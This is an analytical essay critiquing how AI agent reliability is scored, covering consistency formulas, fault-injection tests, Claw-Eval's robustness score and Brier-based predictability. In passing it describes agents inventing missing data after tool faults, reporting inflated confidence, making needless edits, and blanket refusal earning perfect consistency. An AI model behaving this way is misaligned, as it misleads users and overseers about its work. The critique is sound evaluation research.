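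Princeton's correction notice attributes the error to dividing by K − 1. That can't be the whole explanation, because dividing by K makes the fraction exactly 1, and every task with both passes and fails still scores zero. The deeper problem was the denominator, p̂(1 − p̂), which is the variance of pass-or-fail results, so the formula divided the variance by itself. The corrected version works because it divides by ¼, the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have. Rabanser and colleagues chose the old denominator to separate consistency from accuracy, but that is impossible on a single task because the success rate determines the variance.

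*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a second case of a formula that didn't match its name. An evaluation tool computed pass@5 by counting unit tests as if they were separate attempts. One submission that passed 4 of its 10 tests got a pass@5 of 0.976, and another that passed 2 of 5 got a perfect 1, although each was a single attempt that failed most of its tests.

### The bias that remains at five runs

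Even the corrected score is too high on average. If an agent's true success rate on a task is p, then p̂ averages p and has variance p(1 − p)/K. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

With five runs, a coin-flip agent that should score 0 averages 0.2, and the erratic agent averages 0.23 instead of 0.04. The steady agent still scores 1. The inflation is greatest for the least consistent agents and shrinks with more runs (to 0.05 for the coin-flip agent at 20 runs), so scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

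Dividing the preprint's sample variance by ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 removes the bias. Four successes in five runs then score 0.2, and three score −0.2. The negative scores have to stay in the average, because clipping them would bring the bias back. Princeton's notice defends the other choice on the ground that the score should describe the observed runs rather than a hypothetical population. That is reasonable for a description, but a company that requires a minimum consistency score before launch, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest, is interested in future runs.

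### Steady success, steady failure and steady refusal

Outcome consistency depends only on passes and fails. In the airline example, an agent scores 1 whether it refuses the forbidden cancellation, carries it out or gives up, as long as it does the same thing on all five runs. An agent that refused every request, legitimate or not, would have perfect consistency.

Princeton's notice says the metric measures whether the agent returns "the same final response every single time", but the formula is less strict. Five different wrong answers to a GAIA question also score 1. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave different incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked the same question. They argue that low outcome consistency would have exposed the problem, but if all ten answers were wrong, the chatbot's outcome consistency on that question was perfect.

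An agent with average accuracy a also can't score below (2a − 1)² on outcome consistency, which favors very weak and very strong agents. On Princeton's leaderboard, the least accurate agent (16.7%) has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate one (80.0%). An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest score, 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also be consistent partly because they fail consistently, which Rabanser and colleagues give as the likely reason some models are more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

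A good argument for rewarding agents that fail on the same tasks every time is that developers can debug those tasks or stop assigning them to the agent, but this only helps if someone knows which tasks they are.

### Silent failures in coding agents

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) studied failures that nobody would notice without a correct test. Four models each attempted 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per repair. Mehta recorded how often the agent submitted a patch and how often the patch passed the project's tests. A "silent semantic failure" is a task on which the agent submitted a patch in all five runs and none passed the tests.

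| Model | Runs that submitted | Runs that worked | Silent failures (of 50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

For every model, tasks clustered at zero or five successes out of five runs. Llama 4's silent failures alone put its outcome consistency at 0.66 or higher. Claude's silent failures, together with the 27 tasks it solved on all five runs, put its outcome consistency at 0.68 or higher. These minimums are almost equal, although Claude's patches worked more than three times as often as Llama 4's.

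In one task, the Astropy library silently converted a certain kind of array, and the right fix was to remove the conversion. On all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning. GPT-5 made the same mistake. Mehta argues that this is typical and that agents repeat a fixed misreading of the problem. GPT-5's failed patches for this task had a textual overlap of 0.27, against 0.01 for patches from different tasks. That baseline is a weak comparison, since two patches for one bug will usually touch the same code. Mehta's term "confident" is also loose, because Mehta inferred confidence from the agents' submitting a patch and didn't ask them how sure they were.

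Mehta then gave the agents bug reports for bugs that were already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Every model edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs. A benchmark where every task needs a change would not detect this habit, and an agent that has it can still be very consistent on that benchmark.

### Paths and resources

Runs can end the same way after taking different routes. Rabanser and colleagues compare routes with two scores:

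- Distributional consistency compares how large a share of each run goes to each type of action. The difference between two runs is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for runs with no action type in common.
- Sequence consistency counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, and divides by the length of the longer list.

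Each score is 1 minus the average difference over all pairs of runs. If one run looks up the customer, then the booking, and then refuses, and another takes the same steps but looks up the booking first, distributional consistency is 1 and sequence consistency is 0.33.

Agents on the leaderboard score between 0.77 and 0.90 on distributional consistency and between 0.58 and 0.78 on sequence consistency. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and conclude that agents choose similar actions but vary the order. Some of this gap comes from the formulas. If one run takes three different actions and another takes the same three in the same order and then repeats the last, distributional consistency is about 0.98 but sequence consistency is 0.75.

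Action types also leave out the arguments an agent passes to each tool, such as the number of the booking that an airline's agent cancels. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 tool-calling tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Agents chose the same tools in the same order fairly reliably, with an average score of 0.87, but their consistency in the arguments they passed was only 0.69.

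One objection to scoring trajectory consistency is that varied paths may be useful. An agent that knows several routes can get around an obstacle, and a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and reply that users can reweight or drop any dimension that conflicts with their goals. They also note that order can matter even if every run succeeds. An agent that charges the card before checking the stock on some runs, and after on others, will leave different problems behind if it is interrupted. Both points seem right, but together they imply that trajectory consistency is a requirement only for some jobs, whereas the overall reliability score includes it by default.

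Agents that behave more consistently can also perform better. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that estimates, at each turn, how far future runs from that point will diverge. With this score, run-to-run variation fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and final task progress improved in all eight.

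For resource consistency, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each resource across runs by its mean. They average these ratios and convert the result, x, into a score of e^(−x). The leaderboard's scores range from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds to a typical spread of roughly 20% to 40% of the mean. They use only successful runs so that failures don't distort the measurements, but this means they can't measure spread on a task that an agent solves only once. Running time also varies with how busy the provider's servers are, and that variance is irrelevant when comparing models.

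These scores barely agree with each other in Mehta's data, though they should if they all measured a single property. Variation in the number of steps correlated at only 0.14 with differences in the commands, and had no positive correlation with differences in the patches. Claude had the steadiest step counts but the least similar patches. Gemini had the most similar commands, partly because it got stuck in loops. On one task, all five of its runs repeated the same few reading commands up to the 250-step limit without editing anything, which counts as perfect outcome consistency.

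### Longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested how reliability changes as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 episodes.

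With the simpler scaffold, average single-attempt success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 50.5% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, and was 52.1% on the longest tasks. The type of work mattered more than its length. On a partial-credit score, software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

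Khanal and colleagues call this "reliability decay" and define the decay curve in terms of pass^k, but these figures are pass@1. Their "reliability rank" is also a ranking by pass@1 on the longest tasks. They have shown that accuracy falls on longer tasks. Because they ran every task three times, their data could also be used to calculate pass^3 for each task length, which would measure the loss of reliability directly.

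Their "variance amplification factor" has a similar problem. It divides the variance of success rates across long tasks by the variance across short ones, but they interpret it as a change in variability between runs. They were surprised to find that the best models had the highest values, and concluded that high amplification is a sign of capability. If an agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, the variance across tasks is a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy. The last column below applies this formula to the published accuracies.

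| Model | Accuracy, shorter tasks | Accuracy, longer tasks | Reported factor | Factor from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

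Kimi K2.5 has the largest discrepancy of the ten models. Two accuracy figures reproduce most of the pattern, so the factor adds little information about whether an agent behaves consistently across repeated runs.

The study also reports a "meltdown" rate, and again two of the best models, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, had the highest rates on the longest tasks (19% and 13%). Khanal and colleagues describe a meltdown as incoherent behaviour, such as looping over the same tool calls. But their detector flags a rise in the variety of tools used within a window of five calls, and their threshold requires at least four different tools. It can therefore flag an agent that is working normally when it searches the web, opens a page, reads a file and writes a note, and it misses an agent that repeats the same call until it runs out of steps.

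## Scores for recovery from tool faults

Evaluators use fault injection to test what an agent does when one of its tools breaks, which repeated runs under normal conditions don't show. The method comes from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a computer service to see whether the rest keeps working. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents by injecting timeouts, rate limits (refusals because of too many requests), partial responses and changes in data format, each at several levels of intensity.

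How hard such a test is depends on how many faults reach the agent, which can differ a great deal from the number injected.

### Accuracy with faults and without

Rabanser and colleagues define fault robustness as

min(accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, 1).

An agent that solves 60% of tasks normally and 54% with faults scores 0.90. If it happens to solve 66% with faults, the cap reduces its score from 1.10 to 1.

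The paper illustrates the construct with a research assistant whose search tool returns an error and whose next web page times out. A robust assistant retries the search after a pause, switches to another search engine if that fails, and notes in its report that one source was unavailable. A brittle one gives up, invents the missing content, or treats the error as if the search had found no results. The formula doesn't measure any of these behaviors directly. GAIA scores only the final answer, so a note about the missing source doesn't raise the score.

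### How many faults reach the agent

The paper prints pseudocode for the wrapper, the piece of test software that sits between the agent and its tools. For each call, the wrapper does the following:

1. With probability 0.8, it runs the tool normally. Otherwise it picks a fault. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors make up 90% of faults, and truncated, malformed or empty responses make up the rest.
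2. It makes up to three recovery attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If one succeeds, the wrapper runs the tool and returns the normal result.
3. If all three attempts fail, it returns the fault to the agent.

The accompanying text says that the agent may retry the operation, but in the pseudocode the wrapper retries, and a random number determines whether the retry succeeds. When the wrapper recovers, the agent could notice only a delay of at most 0.3 seconds.

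All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so 10.5% of faults reach the agent, affecting 2.1% of its calls. Over ten calls, the chance that at least one fault reaches it is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or about 19%. The last column below gives the expected score of an agent that cannot recover and so fails every episode in which a fault reaches it.

| Calls per episode | Episodes with a visible fault | The same, if the wrapper never retried | Score with no ability to recover |
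|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 67% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 19% | 89% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 35% | 99% | 0.65 |
| 40 | 57% | over 99% | 0.43 |

So at ten calls per episode, an agent that collapses at the first error would still score about 0.81.

This calculation uses the pseudocode as printed, and the software that produced the scores may behave differently. It could let even fewer faults through, because the study's general settings include up to three retries for transient API failures. If those retries apply outside the wrapper, they would catch some of the remaining faults.

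The faults that get through are mostly easy to handle. Faults occur independently on each call, so repeating a failed call works 97.9% of the time. No tool stays down long enough to force the agent to switch tools or escalate. Empty responses, which an agent could most easily mistake for "no results", make up 2% of faults and would reach the agent on about one call in 2,400. At ten calls per question, one pass through GAIA's 165 questions would produce fewer than one empty response on average.

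Retrying is also safer than in a real service, because in the pseudocode the tool never runs on a call that ends in a fault. A real refund tool might issue the refund and then time out before confirming it, and a retry could then pay the customer twice. An agent that checks whether a write went through before retrying it scores no higher here for doing so.

The wrapper's success rates are the same for every agent, so the recoveries it makes are no evidence about any of them. It is still reasonable to simulate automatic retries, because many production systems also use them, and an agent in service would see only the failures that remain.

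### Near-perfect scores

On Princeton's leaderboard, 8 of the 15 agents have a fault robustness of 1.00 and 12 have at least 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that "models handle genuine technical failures gracefully" but remain vulnerable when their instructions are reworded, a contrast they call counterintuitive.

Agents may score higher on fault robustness than on robustness to rewording largely because faults reach them in fewer episodes. In the rewording test, every episode has a reworded instruction, and the average agent on the leaderboard scores 0.86, a loss of 14% of its accuracy. With ten calls per episode, only 19% of episodes contain a fault that reaches the agent. If such a fault did as much damage as a rewording, the average fault robustness would be 1 − 0.19 × 0.14, or 0.97, which matches the actual average. The close match is partly luck, because the number of calls is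 an assumption, but the scores are not good evidence that agents tolerate faults better than rewordings.

Rabanser and colleagues describe the scores as a ceiling effect and say that their disturbances cover only a small part of what agents meet in deployment. They ask for benchmarks with wider and harsher changes. The evidence supports this caution more than it supports the word "gracefully".

### Weak agents, noise and the cap

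The least accurate agent on the leaderboard solves 16.7% of its tasks and has a fault robustness of 1.00. A weak agent can validly score this high, since the ratio is meant to separate robustness from ability. But the ratio is much noisier for a weak agent, and it covers only the tasks that the agent can solve, which are probably shorter and have fewer calls that can fail.

Princeton's GAIA results give an estimate of the noise. Two agents, with accuracies of 12.9% and 79.2%, have the same outcome consistency, 0.84. After correction for the five-run bias, that consistency implies an average variance, p(1 − p), of about 0.05 per task, or about 8 over 165 tasks, so the number of tasks solved typically varies by about three from one pass to the next. A difference of three tasks changes the ratio by about 0.02 for the strong agent, which solves about 131 tasks per pass, and by about 0.14 for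 the weak agent, which solves about 21.

Capping scores at 1 then hides half of this noise. Princeton University interprets a score of 1 as meaning that the disturbance caused no degradation. But if agents were tested with faults in only a single pass, a weak agent that truly lost a tenth of its successes to faults would still score 1.00 roughly one time in four. Ten of the 15 agents score 1.00 on GAIA. If faults had no effect, about half of the uncapped ratios would be above 1 by chance, so publishing those ratios would help show how much of the clustering at 1.00 is due to noise.

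Fault robustness can still show a large drop. One agent with 33.2% accuracy on GAIA scores 0.62, which ordinary variation between runs can't easily explain. Under the pseudocode, an agent with no ability to recover would get that score if it made about 22 calls per episode. A fault in the test software could also produce it, and the ratio can't distinguish the two explanations. In Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, which appears to show an earlier round of results, only four of 12 agents score 1.00, and the lowest score is 0.77. Princeton repaired its GAIA scaffold before the final version, but the set of agents also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs.

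Faults can raise accuracy. If the lookup tool is down, an agent that would have made the forbidden cancellation may give up instead and pass the task. If this raises the overall ratio above 1, capping the ratio at 1 hides the increase.

### Changed formats and reworded instructions

Environment robustness and prompt robustness use the same capped ratio with different disturbances, so they share its problems. Because all three scores divide by the same baseline accuracy, a baseline that is high by chance lowers them all. Some of the agreement between the scores therefore comes from the shared baseline and doesn't count as convergent evidence.

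To test environment robustness on τ-bench, the software renames data fields, changes "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and wraps each tool's response in an extra layer. It translates renamed parameters back before the tool runs, so the agent only has to follow the new interface. On GAIA, the software also changes the question itself. In the paper's example, a question about the population of Paris gains a "please" and a "thank you", loses a capital letter, and has its date written out in words. These changes are close to a rewording, so the environment score on GAIA partly measures prompt robustness. Rabanser and colleagues call the changes a "tractable proxy" for a broader concept, and say they leave out schema migrations, new API versions and shifting document layouts.

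Small task sets also make these scores hard to interpret. In an earlier set of τ-bench results from Princeton, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 1.00 with faults, 1.00 with rewordings and 0.72 with changed formats. The agent solves about eight of the 26 tasks per pass, so 0.72 means losing two or three of them, which is little evidence of a specific weakness with formats.

The prompt robustness test uses GPT-4o to rewrite each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. GPT-4o is instructed to keep all the original information, but the only automatic checks the paper describes remove stray formatting and very short outputs, so the meaning can still change. One sample question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording shown in the paper names both France and Paris, which gives away two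 steps of the reasoning. A rewording that dropped a detail would make the task harder, and the agent would lose robustness points for GPT-4o's mistake.

### Claw-Eval's count of recovered tools

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the record of tool calls to measure recovery from faults. The benchmark has 300 tasks, and the 161 in its general group include work with simulated services such as email, calendars and customer records. When fault injection is on, each call to a simulated service can fail independently. Rate limits make up 35% of the faults, server errors another 35%, and delays of two to four seconds the remaining 30%.

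Their robustness score is

tool types recovered ÷ tool types that met an injected error,

and it is 1 if no tool met an error. A tool type counts as recovered if the agent later gets a successful response from it.

At a nominal fault rate of 20%, rate limits and server errors affect 14% of calls. If nothing intercepts them, about 78% of ten-call episodes contain at least one of these errors, compared with 19% under Princeton's pseudocode at the same nominal rate. Two studies that both report a "20% fault rate" can therefore differ widely in how often their agents encounter faults.

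If a tool that finds bookings by number fails once, an agent that repeats the call until it works scores 1. An agent scores 0 if it finds the same booking through the customer's profile and never needs the broken tool again, or if it escalates to a human because it can't verify the booking. Ye and colleagues measure how many kinds of tool an agent recovers and deliberately ignore the number of retries. An agent that repeats a call fifty times during a rate limit therefore gets the same credit as one that waits and tries once, although the repeated calls could prolong the problem in a real service.

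Counting tool types also leaves out what the agent was trying to do. If the booking lookup fails for one customer and later works for another, the tool type counts as recovered even if the agent never reads the first customer's booking.

### Robustness in the total score

The robustness score enters a total for each attempt:

total = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness).

Completion is the weighted share of the task's requirements that the agent met. Safety falls to 0 if the agent takes any action the task forbids, which makes the total 0. An attempt passes if its total is at least 0.75.

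An agent that retries blindly and completes 69% of the requirements passes with a score of 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 = 0.752, while an agent that switches to another tool and completes 93% fails with a score of 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.744.

Ye and colleagues injected no faults in their main comparison of 14 models, so by the printed definition every attempt has a robustness of 1. An agent that did nothing would therefore get a total score of 0.20. In one of their worked examples, an agent had to find a moment in a video and crop a frame around a dog. Its time interval overlapped the correct one by only a quarter, and its crop cut off part of the dog. It scored 0.45 for completion, but full marks for robustness raised its total to 0.56.

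Tools can also fail when nobody has injected a fault. Ye and colleagues used a language model to classify 648 cases in which a model failed a general task on all three attempts, and in 8.2% of them the agent hit a tool error and did not recover from it. The printed formula ignores such errors because they were not injected. But the reason given for full marks in the worked examples is "no tool errors", so the software may count them.

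In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues injected faults at rates up to 60%. Pass@3 (at least one pass in three attempts) stayed nearly flat, while pass^3 (passes in all three attempts) fell by up to 24 percentage points. At a 60% fault rate, Claude Opus 4.6 kept about 95% of its fault-free pass@3 score and about 80% of its fault-free pass^3 score. The model therefore looks more robust to a user who needs one success in three attempts than to a user who needs all three to succeed.

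The fall in pass^3 suggests that faults hurt agents when enough of them reach the agent, but it overstates the loss of completed work by an unknown amount because the pass mark applies to a total that includes the robustness score. An attempt with a completion score of 0.85 gets a total of 0.88 if the agent recovered every tool and 0.68 if it recovered none, so it can change from a pass to a fail even when the agent completed the same work. Recomputing pass^3 from completion and safety alone would separate the loss of completed work from the effect of the robustness score.

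Human labels don't settle whether the formula measures recovery well. Ye and colleagues had annotators review 15 robustness failures that their software had flagged and an LLM judge had missed, and the annotators agreed with the software on 13. But they judged whether a failure was present under the task's rubric, so their agreement shows only that the software mostly applied its definition correctly.

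### Faults that a retry can't fix

Ye and colleagues restrict the robustness score to transport failures, such as server errors. They build semantic faults into individual tasks and score them under completion or safety. In one task, a user's VPN won't connect. The knowledge base returns one article that recommends installing a program and another that says the company is replacing it. Neither call produces an error, and retrying returns the same two articles. Only two of the 14 models passed this task on all three attempts. In another task, the to-do list includes work scheduled for days that are already full in the calendar, and no model passed even once.

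Keeping these faults separate makes the score easier to interpret, provided that readers know what it excludes. An agent could have a perfect robustness score and still act on outdated information every time. If "robustness" includes noticing that a tool has returned bad data, the score underrepresents the construct and leaves out what seems to be the harder part.

### How each formula treats an agent's response

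Other researchers label each response to a fault directly. The table instead shows how the responses affect the scores from these two formulas. "Cannot see" means that the response doesn't affect the score by itself.

| Response to a fault | Fault robustness (capped accuracy ratio) | Claw-Eval's robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Retries until the tool works | Rewards it if the final result is correct | Rewards it, however many retries it takes |
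| Checks whether a write went through before retrying | Cannot see it, because a faulted call never runs the tool in the printed wrapper | Cannot see the check; rewards a later success |
| Switches to another tool and finishes the task | Rewards it | Punishes it unless the failed tool later works |
| Escalates a request that it should have completed | Punishes it | Punishes it unless the failed tool later works |
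| Gives up on a request that it should have refused | Rewards it, because the final state is correct | Punishes it unless the failed tool later works |
| Invents the missing data | Punishes it only if the final result is wrong | Cannot see the invention; punishes the failure to recover the tool |
| Tells the user that a source was unavailable | Cannot see it | Cannot see it |
| Later uses the same tool successfully for something else | Cannot see it | Rewards it as a recovery |

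## Stated confidence as a measure of predictability

An agent that fails does less damage if it warns the user that it has probably failed. An airline, for example, could then have its staff check only the doubtful cases. Rabanser and colleagues call this property predictability and define it as the ability to recognize when failure is likely.

The predictability measure uses a rating from 0 to 100 that the agent gives itself after each task, with its full conversation history in view. The test software divides the rating by 100 and compares the result with the episode's pass-or-fail verdict.

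### Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and solves 50. It reports 95% confidence on 40 of the tasks and solves 30 of those. It reports 85% on the other 60 and solves 20.

Calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and success. The software sorts the tasks into ten equal bands of confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks in its band. Here the gaps are 20 and about 52 percentage points, so the error is 0.39. The published calibration score is 1 minus the error, or 0.61.

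Discrimination, or AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The example has 50 successes and 50 failures, which make 2,500 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 1,200 pairs, and the two tie in 1,100. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Princeton University gives half credit for ties, but the formula printed in the paper gives none, which would lower the score to 0.48. An agent that always reports the same confidence scores 0.5 with half credit for ties and 0 without it.

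The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. At 95% confidence, a success adds 0.0025 to the total and a failure adds 0.9025. The example agent's Brier score is 0.38. Subtracting this from 1, so that higher is better, gives 0.62.

Only the last of these numbers, the Brier score, is used as the predictability score in the overall reliability score. Princeton University treats the other two as diagnostics, reasoning that the Brier score already reflects both.

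### What moves the Brier score

It also reflects something else. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out a formula that Murphy published for weather forecasts in 1973:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

- The calibration term is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the success rate at that confidence.
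- Resolution is the average squared gap between the success rate at each confidence and the overall success rate. It is zero if the agent succeeds equally often whatever confidence it states.
- Base-rate uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the agent's accuracy. It peaks at 0.25, when the agent solves half its tasks.

The base-rate uncertainty term in the Brier score depends only on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe all twelve of their metrics as "independent of raw accuracy". The term doesn't affect a comparison between two weather forecasters who predict the same rain, because it is identical for both. But agents predict their own successes, so each has its own base rate. For the same reason, Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns medical researchers against comparing Brier scores across groups with different base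 rates.

Accuracy can affect the calibration term as well. Consider an agent that says 90% after every task:

| | 80% accuracy | 30% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| **Published predictability** | **0.83** | **0.43** |
| AUROC, with half credit for ties | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In both columns, the agent's stated confidence gives no indication of which tasks it got wrong. Its predictability still falls by 0.40, mostly through the calibration term. Harder tasks alone would cause this fall, although one could defend it because a claim of 90% confidence misleads users much more when actual accuracy is 30%. An agent that becomes more accurate while still reporting 90% confidence gains 0.08 in predictability for every ten percentage points of accuracy, which may partly explain why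 accuracy and predictability rise together across models.

Reporting the same confidence after every task provides a baseline for judging real agents. Always reporting 50% scores 0.75 at any accuracy, and nine of the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard score lower. Only three score higher than they would have by always reporting their own average accuracy. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has a predictability of 0.43. If it had reported 16.7% every time, it would have scored 0.86, the highest on the leaderboard, but its stated confidence would not have helped users tell its few successes from its failures.

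The Brier skill score is a partial fix. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes it as the Brier score normalized by that of a naive system, usually calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the two. If the naive system always states the base rate, that system scores 0 at any accuracy, while the agent that always says 90% scores −0.06 at 80% accuracy and −1.71 at 30%. The penalty for overconfidence still depends on accuracy, but both negative scores show that the agent's stated confidence is worse than always stating the base rate. Siegert recommends a stronger reference than the base rate where one is easily available. For GAIA, that could be the agent's success rate at each of the three difficulty levels.

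### Better calibration without better discrimination

Suppose the example agent has a successor that also solves 50 tasks in 100 but reports 50% confidence every time, so its calibration is perfect. Its AUROC has dropped from 0.70 to 0.50, and users can no longer use its confidence to decide which results to check. Yet its predictability has risen from 0.62 to 0.75.

Rabanser and colleagues found a milder version of this. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than their predecessors. Anyone who saw only the Brier score could have mistaken the better calibration for progress on both. On the leaderboard, the most accurate agent has a predictability of 0.81 but an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. Another agent has a lower predictability,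 0.74, but discriminates much better, with an AUROC of 0.71.

The improvement on τ-bench also started from a low baseline. For most models, excluding the least confident episodes raised accuracy no more than excluding random ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random exclusion.

Calibration error on its own would be a worse headline figure than the Brier score. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that its inventors had judged by calibration error. On one set of images, the method cut the calibration term by about 92%, but it also cut discrimination by 82% and reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. The Brier score more than doubled, reflecting the damage. Resin recommends reporting the score's components alongside the total. Rabanser and colleagues partly do this by publishing calibration and AUROC, although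 neither enters their overall score separately.

An agent can also get a good AUROC by recognizing hard tasks, without being able to detect whether a particular attempt went wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these two abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Hathidara trained a small model to predict its own success and found that it could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. Recognizing hard tasks is enough for deciding what to delegate, but deciding whether to check a particular result requires the ability to detect a failed attempt. Princeton's five runs per task would allow a rough estimate of that second ability.

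Comparing stated confidence with a simple baseline would also help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a predictor that used only the step number.

### Before, during and after the task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected confidence estimates at different times on 100 difficult software repairs. A second copy of the model attempting the repair made each estimate. Before the attempt, this copy could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch.

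| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident. They were also slightly better at telling successes from failures before the attempt than after it, even though they had less information. With 100 tasks the differences are not statistically significant, though their direction is the same for every model. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem was. In one case the estimated chance of success rose from 45% to 82% once the reviewer saw the patch, which then failed.

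They also asked for estimates during the attempt. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, by similar amounts on successful and failed attempts. Its calibration error improved from 0.31 to 0.21 while its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, so the better calibration came from a general loss of confidence. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. It also found, in line with the GAIA results, that newer and larger models generally do not discriminate better, except for the Claude models.

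Confidence stated at the end can be much more informative on other tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on two sets of web-research questions and a set of expert-level exam questions. Confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the agents on Princeton's leaderboard. One possible reason is that many of the web questions list several clues, so an agent can check a candidate answer against each one, while a coding agent without the tests has no such check.

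Halfway through a run, however, none of the signals Li and colleagues tried had an average AUROC above 0.60. Agents often switch from one line of search to another (in 87% of runs on one benchmark), so their early confidence is about one they later abandon.

When the agent rates its confidence affects what the predictability score can support. Rabanser and colleagues want confidence to help users decide "whether to act, verify, or defer". After a GAIA question, a user can still discard a doubtful answer. In the forbidden cancellation, the agent rates itself after it has cancelled the booking, when a warning can only help with the repair. The airline needs a confidence rating from just before the agent changes the booking, and the results from Li and colleagues give little reason to assume that a good score at the end implies a good one earlier.

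### The confidence question

Wrong answer keys make justified confidence look excessive, and the wording of the confidence prompt can also shift the predictability score. Rabanser and colleagues ask agents for a "confidence score", not a probability of success, and describe each range in words. For example, 61 to 80 means "Good confidence, minor doubts". An agent with a 95% chance of being right could reasonably choose that range, but if it answers 75, it loses points for underconfidence. AUROC is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

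The prompt also lists what the agent should consider when rating its confidence, including whether it encountered errors during the task. An agent that hit a timeout, retried and got the right answer therefore has a reason to report lower confidence. On τ-bench, the list also includes whether the agent could complete all necessary steps. An agent that correctly refuses to cancel a booking may count the refusal as an unfinished step, while one that wrongly cancels it can report that everything went smoothly.

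If the software can't read a number in the reply, it substitutes a guess based on how many errors occurred during the run, which isn't the agent's own confidence. The guess may predict failure fairly well, and an agent that ignored the format would then get credit for self-knowledge it hasn't shown. Hathidara instead substitutes a neutral 50%, which adds no information about the episode. The choice can matter a lot for weak models. Before training, Hathidara's model gave a readable confidence in only 8% of samples on a simulated shopping task. Leading models presumably do far better, but a published score should come with the share of ratings that the software guessed.

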